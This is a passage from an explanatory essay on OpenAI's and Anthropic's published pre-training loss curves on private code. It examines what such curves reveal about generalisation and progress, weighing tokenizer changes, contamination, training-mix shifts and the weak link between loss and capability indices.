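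The first line averages over a much less regular history. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08 in roughly a year. The loss then changed very little for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on the chart even though almost three years separate them. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. At the recent pace, a fall of 0.08 takes about six months, so the latest improvement is fast but has some precedent in the series.

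### What the curve says about generalisation

The chart shows that newer models predict one private body of code much better than older ones did, but not that they generalise better. Calculating the raw gap also requires each model's loss on held-out data from its own training contexts, which OpenAI did not publish. If that loss fell by the same amount, the gap has not changed. There is also no within-context reference, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining 0.76 a model trained on OpenAI's code could remove.

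Most training corpora include public code, and a software company's internal code presumably resembles it in language, libraries and style, even though it comes from a new source. The result therefore helps predict how well a model will do on other companies' private code, but it is weaker evidence about performance on court judgments or hospital notes.

A change in the training mix could exaggerate the progress further. AI companies have commercial reasons to train on more code, since programming is one of the main uses of their models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code as one source of future gains. If that share has grown since 2022, part of the fall in loss occurred because the training data became more similar to the test set. OpenAI could check this by publishing losses on several other held-out corpora. A similar fall on private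 correspondence or unpublished books would be much stronger evidence of a general improvement.

The age of the code may also favour the newer models. The test set is fixed, and if much of its code is recent, GPT-3.5 had to predict calls to libraries that did not exist when its training data were collected, while the newest models were trained on public code that uses them. Lazaridou and colleagues' control model had the same kind of advantage. Plotting the losses separately for code written in different years would show how much this matters.

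A smaller concern, reported by Mowshowitz, is that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually cuts text into fewer tokens. If it produced 5% fewer tokens on this code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change would make progress after GPT-4 look slower, and might explain part of the plateau. It could not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again around that time. Reporting the losses per byte would avoid this problem.

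OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Sampling error alone almost certainly can't explain the recent fall, because every model is scored on the same code and a difficult file raises all the losses together. If the set had 400 files and the difference between two models varied from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.06, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.003. That is far smaller than the fall of more than 0.1, but larger than many of the differences between neighbouring models on the plateau.

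Contamination would lower the losses of any model trained on the test code. Keeping a private codebase out of training prevents the most obvious form of contamination. But programmers copy from public projects, and companies publish some of their internal tools, so fragments of the test set may still have reached the training data. A search for exact matches would not show how much these fragments lowered the losses, because unrelated programs share so many lines.

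Information about this code could also leak through model selection if OpenAI's researchers compare training methods by their loss on it. The fall in loss is so large that lucky selection is unlikely to explain much of it, but a method that suits OpenAI's code might still do less well elsewhere.

### Catching up or speeding up

The cause of the break in February 2026 is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a critic of METR's analysis, thinks the chart mostly shows OpenAI recovering from a bad period. According to gw, the company failed to scale up its training for about two years, then released a model known internally as Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as the result of two years of research. After that, gw argues, OpenAI could quickly apply its accumulated improvements and use computing power it already had, so the fall is steep because several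 years of ordinary progress arrived together. gw does not claim that this explanation is certainly true, but considers it the one that alternatives must improve on, and faults METR for leaving it out.

The long plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 fits this account well. So does the average over the whole period, because a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years is just under 0.06 a year, which is between METR's two slopes. A lasting acceleration would also fit these points, though, and the steeper line covers less than a year. If OpenAI has been catching up, its losses should soon start to fall more slowly. If its research has become faster, for instance because AI does more of it, the steep fall should continue for longer, at least until the loss approaches the lowest value that this code allows. OpenAI lists not knowing that value among the limitations of its proposal.

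Raschka would like the same losses plotted against the computation used in training instead of the release date. This chart would show whether the recent models did better than expected for their size or were simply much larger. It would not separate out the effect of the training mix.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic responded with the losses of its own Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training.

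Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the levels of the two curves can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The shapes can be compared, but only with care, because a company that increased its share of code, or that tests on code from a different period, could have a steeper curve without having made more general progress.

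Both companies published these numbers as part of a debate about whether AI developers should agree to limits based partly on loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider such limits helpful but worse than other ways of slowing development. They also think a third party could fairly easily make one dataset for testing every company's models. That would be valuable for research whether or not developers agree to limits. The dataset would need to contain many kinds of text, and losses on it would need to be reported per byte. It would also have to stay private, since publishing it would let it into the next round of training data. Someone would have to run unreleased base models on it, and companies may be reluctant to allow that.

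Kaplan's main reservation is that the loss curve does not show improvements from reinforcement learning, because loss describes the model before that stage. Reinforcement learning comes later in training and rewards the model for good answers.

### Equal losses and unequal capabilities

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists losses for four OpenAI models from Anthropic's post, together with their scores on AECI, an index of general capability.

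| Model | Loss before further training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. For comparison, Epoch AI's similar index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

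GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but came third. It scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, which had a higher loss, and neither of these two is a reasoning model. Loss seems much more useful for comparing models that have had similar further training than for comparing models that haven't.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) examines open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It tracks how the capability of reasoning models changes over time when the perplexity of the underlying base model stays the same. At fixed perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in perplexity.

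The result hardly changed when Ivanov calculated perplexity on code, on web text or on a miscellaneous set of training data. This gives some support for using code alone, since a large shift towards code in the training mixes could have made the three results differ. But the result concerns the relation between perplexity and capability over time, and does not show that losses fell equally on all three corpora. Some of the models may also have been trained on the public test text. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, whose training data may have changed in other ways.

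Loss and capability have also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines by fitting them to earlier models and testing them on later ones. On three of four measures, progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and the best-fitting trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the one for other models. OpenAI's losses were nearly flat at the time. In 2026 the losses fell steeply, while the Epoch index and another index, MCI, showed no break in their trends.

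METR hypothesises that the second mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, but a benchmark score also depends on how much a model gains from writing thousands of tokens before its answer. If that gain varies between models, a capability index can rise smoothly while the base model improves in jumps. One could test this by giving old and new models the same range of output limits and comparing how their scores rise as the limit increases.

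However, capability scores are not a cleaner test of generalisation. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it.

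Benchmarks can also resemble the training data more than their names suggest. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports on models trained on different corpora and compares their scores with a very crude measure of similarity, the word-level cross-entropy

$$H = -\sum_w q(w)\,\log p(w),$$

where $q(w)$ is how often word $w$ occurs in the benchmark and $p(w)$ is how often it occurs in the training corpus. The measure ignores word order completely. Even so, models consistently scored higher on a benchmark when their training corpus had a lower $H$ for it. A corpus with similar vocabulary may also cover similar subjects, so the overlap need not be the direct cause. But an evaluator who sees one model beat another on a benchmark should calculate $H$ for both training corpora, where they are available, before concluding that the better model copes better with unfamiliar material.
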